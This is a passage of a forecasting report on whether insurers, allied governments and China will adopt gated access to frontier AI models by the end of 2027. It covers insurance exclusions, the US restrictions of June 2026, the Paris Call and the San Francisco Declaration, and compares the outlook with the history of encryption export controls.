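| A standard GSA or Department of War clause gates a frontier model, as the procurement question requires | 12% |

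About five points of the 12% estimate come from the Pentagon's AI security framework, and about three from an emergency clause after a serious incident. The rest covers GSA adding a gate to its own clause, or a buyer requiring the outside audits that six companies promised in the White House Accord. The estimate is higher than the 8% for the seven regulators because purchasing departments can act by interim rule and Congress has already told the Pentagon to write AI security terms.

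### How insurers make rules

Before selling a cyber policy, an insurer sends the applicant a questionnaire. A company with poor answers may pay more or receive no offer, and one that answers falsely can lose its policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel its policy with International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

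Insurers can also offer discounts to customers who take a precaution, or exclude some losses from coverage. An exclusion gives customers a reason to be careful, because they bear the loss. It also removes the insurer's reason to check whether they are careful, which matters a good deal for AI.

### How multi-factor authentication became a condition

Ransomware attacks, in which gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, helped push claims on standalone American cyber policies to about 73 cents for each dollar of premium in 2020, up from an average of 42 cents over the previous five years. Insurers responded by raising prices and questioning applicants more closely. By the end of 2021, American clients of the broker Marsh were paying more than double the previous year's price to renew cyber cover, and many insurers would no longer quote for a company without multi-factor authentication.

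The security company Sophos surveyed 5,600 IT professionals in 31 countries in early 2022. Among organisations with cyber insurance, 94% said the process of getting it had changed over the past year, and 54% said they now needed better security to qualify. Some 97% had changed their defences to improve their insurance position, and 64% had bought new technology or services. Sophos sells such products, so the higher figures warrant caution, but the shift towards stronger security matches what insurers were asking for.

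It is less clear that the safeguards reduced losses. Claims fell from about 65% of premiums in 2021 to 43% in 2022, but premiums also grew by about half, which would explain the whole drop if claims in dollars had stayed flat. The move to remote work had also been pushing companies towards multi-factor authentication, regardless of what insurers required. And an insurer's conditions bind only its customers. GAO reported that 47% of Marsh's clients bought cyber cover in 2020, up from 26% in 2016, and smaller firms bought less of it.

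Still, insurers made one safeguard a normal condition of cover within about two years of heavy losses, without any new law. It took longer for FedRAMP to reach the states and for certification to reach defence contracts.

### AI cover in 2026

Insurers have mostly either excluded AI-related losses or left AI unmentioned in their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional endorsements for January 2026 that exclude losses involving generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several lines of liability insurance that applies to any use of AI.

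Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research institute, read insurers' filings with state regulators for a study published in September. Hinton (2026) reported in *RAND Read The Filings* that they sorted insurers into those that cover AI losses, those that exclude them and those that take no position, and placed most in the last group. They identified that group by elimination, so its size depends on how complete the filings are.

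Firms that help insurers measure risk are no clearer about which policy should pay. The analytics company CyberCube made a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of policy, but left all 66 cells for each insurer to fill in (Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, named four AI loss scenarios, from deepfake payment fraud to an outage at a major AI provider, but did not say which part of a customer's cover would apply to each, according to Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

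Exclusions appear to be becoming more common. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriting evidence about AI, said that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She also said that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that number, but if it is even roughly right, underwriters do not yet know which precaution to demand. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build an AI insurance market that would speed adoption, which implies that the market will not develop soon without intervention.

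A small specialist market ties insurance cover to tests of AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and links insurance to the result. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before insuring its owner against poor performance. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has sold performance guarantees for AI models on similar terms since 2018. These policies require a check on the model before the insurer accepts the risk, much as a release gate requires one before a sale. However, they mainly address errors and breakdowns in the customer's own system, not the help a model might give a criminal.

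Insurers have reacted calmly to frontier hacking models. In June Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer and reinsurer Everest, said of the alarm over Mythos that "the media tends to blow this stuff up", and thought that defenders had the advantage (Sclafane 2026, *Mythos Myths*). In October cyber insurance prices were still falling, even as JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold (Sellers 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*).

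No insurer is publicly known to have made gated access to a frontier model a condition of cover. An insurer could have done so in a private endorsement, especially in the surplus lines market.

### Whether insurers will demand gates

Insurers helped reduce ransomware losses by requiring protections like multi-factor authentication, but the conditions that made this work are mostly missing for AI. People who expect insurers to drive AI safeguards usually reason from such cases, arguing that insurers lose money when customers are careless and so should insist on care.

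| Ransomware, 2020 to 2022 | Frontier hacking models, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claims had jumped | Prices are falling, and no comparable jump in claims has followed Mythos |
| Criminals often came in with stolen passwords, which the safeguard made much less useful | Vetting a company's own staff does nothing about an outsider who uses another model |
| A company could show compliance by answering a few questions | Insurers have no agreed test of whether staff use only vetted accounts |
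| Insurers could afford to lose customers who refused | Insurers are competing for customers |

The obstacle in the second row is the hardest to overcome. Multi-factor authentication protects the company that installs it, so its insurer gains directly. A user gate mainly protects strangers whom someone might attack by misusing the model. The policyholder's insurer gains only if the gate prevents the policyholder's own staff or AI agents from causing a loss that the policy covers.

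The developer's insurer stands to gain the most from user vetting, since a victim might sue OpenAI or Anthropic for letting a criminal use the model. That insurer could ask for strong vetting, but only a handful of these policies would exist and their terms would be confidential. Ordinary cyber insurers are more likely to ask about AI agents, for example whether a person must approve a payment that an agent starts. That condition could apply to any model, old or new.

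Insurers can also respond more cheaply to a danger they cannot measure by excluding it from cover. After years of worry about state-backed cyberattacks, Lloyd's told its underwriters to exclude catastrophic ones from standalone cyber policies from March 2023. The exclusion limited Lloyd's losses and had no obvious effect on how customers defended themselves. Insurers could respond the same way to a large hacking incident involving a frontier model, withdrawing cover without trying to change anyone's conduct.

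The insurance question could still resolve Yes, because it needs only one of the ten largest American cyber insurers to act and accepts named safeguards as well as user vetting. The most likely route is an optional AI endorsement, borrowed from the specialist market, that pays only if the customer's system has passed a named test. The estimated chance that one of the ten sells such a policy by the end of 2027 is 20%. If one does, the chance that its wording becomes public in time is about 60%, which gives an overall chance of roughly 12%. The estimate for a condition that users be vetted is only about 3%. Even a serious loss in early 2027 would probably come too late to change that, since insurers took about two years to make multi-factor authentication routine.

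## Allied governments and China

A defence supplier that needs a restricted model has to accept the terms in its contract. Allied governments are often in the same position, because the leading developers outside China are American and Washington showed in June that it can cut off foreign users overnight. An ally can respond to gated access in three ways:

- It can receive access on a supplier's terms, as a company or agency does when it joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing.
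- It can vet its own users, by deciding which of its hospitals, banks or power companies may have a restricted model.
- It can impose a release gate on developers, by keeping a model off its market until the model passes a test.

Receiving access does not count toward the G7 question, and it takes little more than an application. A government needs an office to run vetting. To gate releases, it also needs legal power over a foreign company and a willingness to go without that company's model.

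### Access as a bargaining tool

A supplier can attach conditions to a model that others want. Anthropic already does this with Glasswing partners, who must meet its security requirements first. Washington could do the same with whole countries, offering early access to those that vet their users or report incidents. An ally would gain from accepting if:

> value of access per month × months until a substitute arrives > cost of running the gate + cost of depending on the supplier

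A gated model's lead may last only months. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills within six to twelve months, according to Free Press Journal. Matthew Ferren, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. Two governments can easily spend that long negotiating. A condition attached to one model would matter much less by the time they signed, so Washington would gain more by attaching it to all future models. The commerce secretary took that approach with Anthropic in the letter that ended the June restrictions.

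Ferren argues that the United States needs allies to build on American AI instead of Chinese AI, and that they won't if Washington cuts off access without warning. Allies therefore have some leverage, which grows with every substitute for American AI they can find.

The public record shows that Washington withheld access from allies and then restored it, but not that it asked them to adopt gated access in return.

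### Access given and withheld, June to October

Free Press Journal, citing Anthropic, lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that gained access when Project Glasswing expanded on 2 June. It cites the Financial Times for the names of partners: Samsung, SK Telecom and SK Hynix in South Korea, the payments network Swift, the settlement firm Euroclear, NATO, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The country list is better supported than the partner list because it is attributed to Anthropic.

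Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. At the G7 summit in Evian, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, sought an exemption for British citizens and companies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) repeats the New York Post's report that the administration refused. The Post cited one unnamed official, who called an exemption for another country "completely illogical". The claim is plausible, because no public record shows an ally getting an exemption before the controls ended on 30 June, and the first partial approval of Mythos 5 went to American organisations. Reuters reported that week that G7 representatives were discussing access for "trusted partners". Both reports could be true, because a government can refuse an exemption now and still discuss a scheme for later.

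Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly warned the other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. The article also reports that Fable 5 returned behind a system for verifying nationality. Anthropic's account, which is the better source, instead describes a new classifier and a worldwide return.

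The next dispute concerned government testers. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays the report, in which a senior official explained that the developers are American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The first model was Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

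Butcher calls the White House's message an order, while Politico's sources described it as a request. Nobody has published the text, so "request" is the safer word. Still, both companies had seen in June what could happen to a developer that displeased the government.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times. The evidence for both the restriction and its end comes from press reports, not official documents.

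If those reports are right, Washington had made allied governments wait behind its own reviewers for access to new models, then let Britain move up. Britain may have offered only goodwill in return, but it is unusual among allies in having something to trade, because its institute runs tests that developers value. For example, Anthropic publicised that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

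### What the allies signed in November

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the nine governments and nine companies that signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Four of the six governments in the G7 question signed (Canada, France, Japan and Britain), but Germany, Italy and the United States did not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

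The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, faster sharing of information about serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control. One commitment comes close to a release gate. It requires signatories to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life. This clause would support any standard an authority wrote that a model had to meet before release. But the Call does not make any customer's access depend on a check, and it creates no penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth. The Call belongs on the first rung of the adoption ladder, with ministers' statements.

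Six days later, on 15 November, ten governments in an American-led group called Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's release, as carried in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The department's photograph caption, reproduced in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), lists the same ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), based on an early Financial Times story, counts nine, including the United States.

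The Financial Times also expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, according to the Chinese portal Phoenix's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted the United States and nine others on 25 November, so ten remains the best-supported number of signatories.

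Some of the confusion comes from Pax Silica having three documents with different signatories.

| Document | Date | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on chips, minerals, energy and AI infrastructure |
| AI opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Preference for growth over strict AI regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Definitions of what to protect, and five working groups |

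The counts for the first two come from ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy. India joined the group in February (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026), and the European Commission joined the original declaration for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Canada was not a member when Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* listed its absence among the criticisms of the group.

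The San Francisco signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software and know-how that a hostile state could use for military advantage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also agreed to enforce their own protective policies more firmly and proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience. The definition of sensitive technology appears to cover the parameters of a frontier model, though the governments have not announced that interpretation. The declaration does not require checks on users. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no trade bans or treaty-like duties, and Phoenix notes that it contains no common list of controlled technologies.

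The June statement is evidence against gated access spreading. Its signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). At the signing, thirteen days after the directive against Anthropic, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Helberg also defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced American models, to protect friendly countries from attacks.

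Together, the two remarks suggest that Washington wants to control access itself and would prefer that allies not build their own release gates. If so, American pressure would favour user gates and discourage release gates. This inference rests on one official's remarks, but it is consistent with the June order, which provides for trusted partners but no release gate.

### Britain

British ministers have called for tougher AI rules but declined to write the strictest ones. In October Narayan was preparing to warn that frontier developers could not regulate themselves, and to announce that operators of critical infrastructure would have to report AI-related security breaches. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the United Nations that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. But in December the business secretary still opposed a national AI law.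 Reporting duties do not restrict access, so Britain is on the first rung.

Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but an American company owns the lab. Britain also hosts Synthesia, which makes video models and signed the Paris Call. Neither company is a frontier developer that answers mainly to British ministers.

Britain's AI Security Institute might see new models later if it gained the power to block their release. Developers now give it early access voluntarily. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office similar access because it is a regulator. The British government's proposed clause on inspecting foreign AI companies would make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill, but only if the companies complied.

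A user gate is more plausible. The British government plans to use frontier AI to defend Whitehall departments from cyberattack, which makes reliable access more valuable and a conditional offer of access harder to refuse. Mild coercion, through a bargain over access, is therefore the mechanism most likely to lead Britain to adopt a gate. The estimated chance of a qualifying gate by the end of 2027 is 10%. Half of that comes from a possible agreement with Washington or a developer about which British organisations may use restricted models, and most of the rest comes from a possible rule for critical infrastructure or government suppliers.

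### The EU and its members

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any ally but has not used them to gate access. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer that has met these duties needs no approval to release a model.

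The Act also lets the Commission restrict access to a model, though the public record shows no use of this power so far. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. An Article 93 demand would resemble the American directive against Fable 5, but with a public legal basis and procedure. RUSI draws the same contrast with the June order, whose threshold is classified.

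The postponements of 2026 did not affect these powers. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay is evidence that concerns about competitiveness strongly influence EU lawmakers.

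The first date also creates a problem for the G7 question because it falls 29 days before the deadline. From then on, a company will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling a hiring tool in the EU. If the tool runs on a frontier model, someone reading the question literally could count that requirement as a release gate. The question should exclude it, along with conditions on a single medical product, because the underlying model would stay on sale.

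Europe's developers include Mistral in France, Black Forest Labs in Germany and Domyn in Italy. All three signed the Paris Call, but none leads the frontier. An incident that harmed Europeans is the most likely trigger for Article 93, so its use would reflect a common shock more than diffusion. The EU is also less willing than Britain to accept American conditions. Some member states feared that Washington's Pax Silica rules were broad enough to limit Europe's freedom to regulate. Critics in France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", a phrase that *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) takes from Euronews. The estimated chance of an EU-level gate by the deadline is 6%, and the chance that France, Germany or Italy imposes one alone is about 3% each. Italy's data protection authority is the most likely to act without waiting for others.

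### Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties and relies on companies to cooperate. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 gives the government more useful powers. Large operators in sectors such as electricity, finance and telecoms must submit plans before they install certain critical systems, and ministers can recommend or order changes. If ministers treated a frontier model as part of such a system, they would have a user gate without a new statute. Japan also changed its procurement guidelines within four months of Australia's Huawei decision, signed both November declarations, and has companies in Glasswing. Japan's most likely path is to follow an American template, through some mixture of coercion and emulation.

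South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most computationally intensive models to assess and reduce risks, but it does not require approval before release. South Korea also has a larger domestic AI industry to protect than most allies. Naver, LG and SK Telecom build their own large models, and in 2025 the government chose five teams to compete for support in building a national model. Domestic developers would therefore resist a release gate that applied to them, but Samsung and SK Hynix need American models to find flaws in their products and would accept vetting to keep access.

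Canada's proposed AI and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Ottawa later wrote a cybersecurity bill, C-8, to let the cabinet direct operators of critical systems, which is the kind of power a user gate requires. Cohere, Canada's main developer, sells models to businesses and signed the Paris Call. Carney's warning at Evian suggests that Canada will first try to depend less on American models. Canada is also not in Pax Silica, one forum where Washington could offer terms. It is more likely to copy a British or French measure than to sign an American one.

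Australia was the first to act on Huawei and acted within days on DeepSeek, both times under powers it already had. It has no frontier developer, and in December 2025 its government chose to rely on existing laws rather than pass a general AI act. Its security agencies can direct departments, and in some circumstances critical infrastructure, so Australia could introduce a user gate quickly. The most likely cause would be learning from close intelligence partners, though no gate has yet produced much to learn from.

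India once tried a release gate. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering undertested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Guidelines published in November 2025 are voluntary. India has developers such as Sarvam and a large market, and it strongly wants access to frontier models, so competition discourages it from trying another gate. It could still accept user vetting as a condition of joining an American group.

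| Government | Rung on the adoption ladder | Domestic developers | Mechanism most likely to move it | Estimated chance of a binding gate by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Statement | Google DeepMind (American-owned), Synthesia | Coercion, through a bargain over access | 10% |
| EU | Binding safety duties, but no gate | Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn | A shared shock | 6% |
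| Japan | Statement | Several, none at the frontier | Coercion and emulation | 7% |
| Canada | Statement | Cohere | Emulation of Britain or France | 5% |
| South Korea | Binding safety duties, but no gate | Naver, LG, SK Telecom | Competition | 5% |
| Australia | None found | None at the frontier | Learning | 5% |
| India | None found since it withdrew the 2024 requirement | Sarvam | Coercion, through a bargain over access | 3% |

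The percentages are judgments and use the same definition of a gate as the G7 question. Outside the EU, the chance of a release gate is about 1%, and the rest of each figure is the chance of a user gate. For the EU, Article 93 raises the chance of a release gate to about 3%, half of the EU's total.

### Building models at home

Allies that dislike a supplier's terms can try to do without it. RUSI expects the June cut-off to strengthen such efforts and describes several. The European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package that includes an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand computing capacity. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT for Latin America in February, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of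 open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A national model can be worth building even if it is weaker than the American ones. A hospital may accept a weaker model that nobody abroad can switch off, and having a fallback lets a government demand better terms from Washington. An open-weight model serves the same purpose more cheaply, since its users hold a copy.

The case against relying on domestic or open models is strongest in cybersecurity, where access to frontier models is gated. Defenders want to find flaws before attackers do, and a model eight months behind will miss some that criminals can already find with a better one. RUSI reports that open models have nearly caught up on some hacking tests but that closed models keep an advantage in the hardest kinds of attack. It also doubts that any country can achieve full independence. A country that trains its own model will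 usually need foreign chips, and one that adapts Qwen replaces one foreign supplier with another.

Investment of this kind makes an ally less likely to accept an American gate, but it does not always make gated access less likely. If BAE Systems and its partners build a powerful model for defence work, they will probably restrict it to approved users, and the British government may well decide who is approved. That user gate would have little to do with diffusion. The G7 question covers only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the forecast would miss such a gate even if it changed who could use AI in Britain.

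### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

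This gates access for foreign companies that want to run a restricted Chinese model on their own servers, but not for those that use it through the developer's service. The American directive of June covered every kind of use and distinguished between people by nationality.

That difference is evidence against copying. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a closer American match. It would have required licences to export the parameters of the most capable closed models, but not those of open models. This resemblance is still weak evidence of copying, because export rules in many countries exempt published technology. China also had a domestic release gate before the United States did. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, largely to control political content.

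Retaliation is more plausible. The October draft came four months after the June directive and a month before Asia-Pacific leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, when Beijing could trade away a new restriction. Beijing made a similar move in August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. It added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a say in the sale. But the October draft would be mild retaliation, since it leaves Americans free to use Chinese models online and to keep those they have already downloaded.

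The third possibility is that Beijing acted for its own reasons. It has kept a catalogue of restricted technology exports since 2001, and the draft extends that practice to a newly valuable industry. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, complied with export rules. The ministry said the October draft was meant partly to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

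A reasonable estimate is a 55% chance that the draft arose mainly for independent reasons, 35% that it was mainly retaliation or bargaining, and 10% that it was mainly copying. The draft is therefore weak evidence that gated access is spreading from Washington, and forecasters should not treat it as making adoption by an ally more likely.

The simplified licence could still change the allies' choices, because it would let Beijing check open-weight models before publication, the only point at which a check is effective. If officials approve every application, little will change for Singapore or anyone else building on Qwen. If they begin to delay or refuse the strongest models, governments that planned to use Chinese open models to avoid American conditions would lose their cheapest substitute and find Washington's terms harder to turn down.

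## What could stop or reverse the spread

Governments have less reason to accept a gate if they can find a good substitute for American models, and they can drop a gate they already have. Reversals affect the forecast because the G7 question counts only measures in force at the end of 31 December 2027.

### Subtracting reversals

The starting estimate of 12% is the chance that at least two governments adopt a gate. To get from adoptions to gates in force, a forecaster multiplies each government's chance of adopting by the chance that its gate lasts:

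> P(in force at the deadline) = P(adopted before the deadline) × P(still in force at the deadline, given adoption)

The second number depends on the kind of measure. Governments seldom drop standing instructions and agreements. The five G7 exclusions of Huawei counted earlier, and the three bans on TikTok that followed the American one, have lasted about 41 government-years in total with no known repeal, but a true repeal rate of up to about 7% a year could still produce that record. A government also gives up more by keeping a gate on a useful model than by keeping a phone ban, so 5% a year is a reasonable estimate.

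Sudden orders end much sooner. The Italian order against ChatGPT, the South Korean one against DeepSeek and the American one against Fable 5 each lasted about two months or less. President Biden revoked Trump's August 2020 orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat after ten months, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. People remember these orders partly because they ended, so the estimate here is that 75% of sudden orders end within a year, rather than all of them.

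A gate could start at any time in the thirteen months, so on average it would have to last about half that long. The table applies these survival rates to the earlier calculation for six governments, which includes the possible shared shock.

| Kind of measure adopted | Dropped within a year | Lasts until the deadline | At least two of six in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and agreements | 5% | 97% | 12% |
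| Two-thirds standing, one-third sudden orders | – | 82% | 10% |
| Sudden orders only | 75% | 52% | 5% |

The middle row is the most realistic, because most of the 12% comes from scenarios with a serious incident, and governments would probably respond to one with some emergency orders. Allowing for reversals therefore lowers the starting estimate to about 10%.

### Encryption, 1992 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. During the Cold War the United States classed nearly all encryption as a munition, so sellers needed a separate licence for each export and had to name the final customer (Diffie and Landau 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

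American allies restricted encryption too, through CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. The 33-member Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom after the Cold War. In December 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded its members to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, although each country still made its own licensing decisions. The policy's spread peaked with this agreement on mass-market encryption, which lasted two years.

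| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The US eases approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1996 | The US allows 56-bit exports if the maker promises to build in key recovery, which lets the authorities obtain a spare key |
| September 1998 | The US drops that condition for 56-bit products |
| December 1998 | Wassenaar members agree to the 64-bit limit |
| January 2000 | The US allows exports of retail products of any key length after one review |
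| June 2000 | The EU ends controls on exports among its members and to close trading partners |
| July 2000 | The US removes licences for exports to the same countries |
| December 2000 | Wassenaar members drop the 64-bit limit, according to Koops, in *Crypto Law Survey* |

By 1999, several pressures had built up against the American export rules on encryption. Online businesses needed strong encryption, and programmers around the world were sharing it as free software. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to build a separate version for export, so the rules had also weakened the products Americans bought. In Europe, reports about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, convinced governments that they needed protection from the United States.

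Congress was also close to acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a House bill to relax the rules, the SAFE Act, had 258 co-sponsors, a majority but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto. Diffie and Landau argue that the administration changed the rules itself to avoid losing control of them to Congress. They also mention that Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support. With so many pressures in the same year, nobody can say which one was decisive.

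The relaxation then spread much as the controls had. Washington matched the EU's decision within weeks, and the privacy group EPIC found that the American change of January 2000 had weakened supporters of strict controls in other countries. This suggests that allies would be less likely to adopt AI gates if Washington dropped its own.

The United States also kept part of the old system. Companies still had to submit retail products for review and wait up to 30 days before shipping them, and some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. Industry regarded the new rules as a victory, but a forecasting question that asked only whether a gate existed could have resolved Yes both before and after they took effect.

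### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It sorted countries into three tiers. About twenty close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and the rest of the world faced caps. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of the most capable closed models.

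Most companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The department also objected that placing countries in the second tier would damage relations with them. A change of government ended the rule, but chipmakers and foreign governments had been complaining about it since January.

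The law firm Mayer Brown describes the withdrawal as a policy of not enforcing the rule, so a gate can remain in the regulations after officials abandon it. The G7 question should therefore count a gate as dropped once the responsible authority announces that it will not enforce the rule.

The US administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, but in June 2026 it imposed broader controls that restricted access to running models as well as their weights.

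### Models that anyone can download

Most evidence suggests that gated models are about six months ahead of open-weight models, though the lead is smaller on some tests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The House report on Chinese models rated Zhipu's newest model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about seven months earlier.

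American and European open models are also improving. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, although a model's size does not show how capable it is. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The same report put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Ergo on two coding tests.

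Critics of gates argue that vetting customers is pointless once criminals can download an equivalent model. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made a related argument about Kimi K3, warning that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". Supporters reply that a lead of a few months lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Anthropic's Glasswing partners have used their early access this way.

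How much time defenders gain depends on how quickly they get access:

> defenders' head start = lead over open models − time to admit defenders − time to repair what they find

If a gated model has a six-month lead, and defenders need one month to get access and three to repair the flaws, they finish two months before attackers catch up. If vetting takes four months instead, they finish a month after. Slow vetting can therefore defeat the purpose of the gate even if the model keeps its lead.

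Open models are more likely to shorten the time each gate lasts than to end gating, because each new frontier model starts with a lead over them. Foreign suppliers of encryption caught up easily because strong encryption cost about as much to build as weak encryption, but few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Gates would lose most of their value if the lead shrank to a few weeks.

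The administration could also try to restrict open models. In July some officials suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese models, in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic did not, according to Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. The framework officials presented in August left out open models. The timing suggests that the letter helped, though open models are also impractical to gate.

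### The courts

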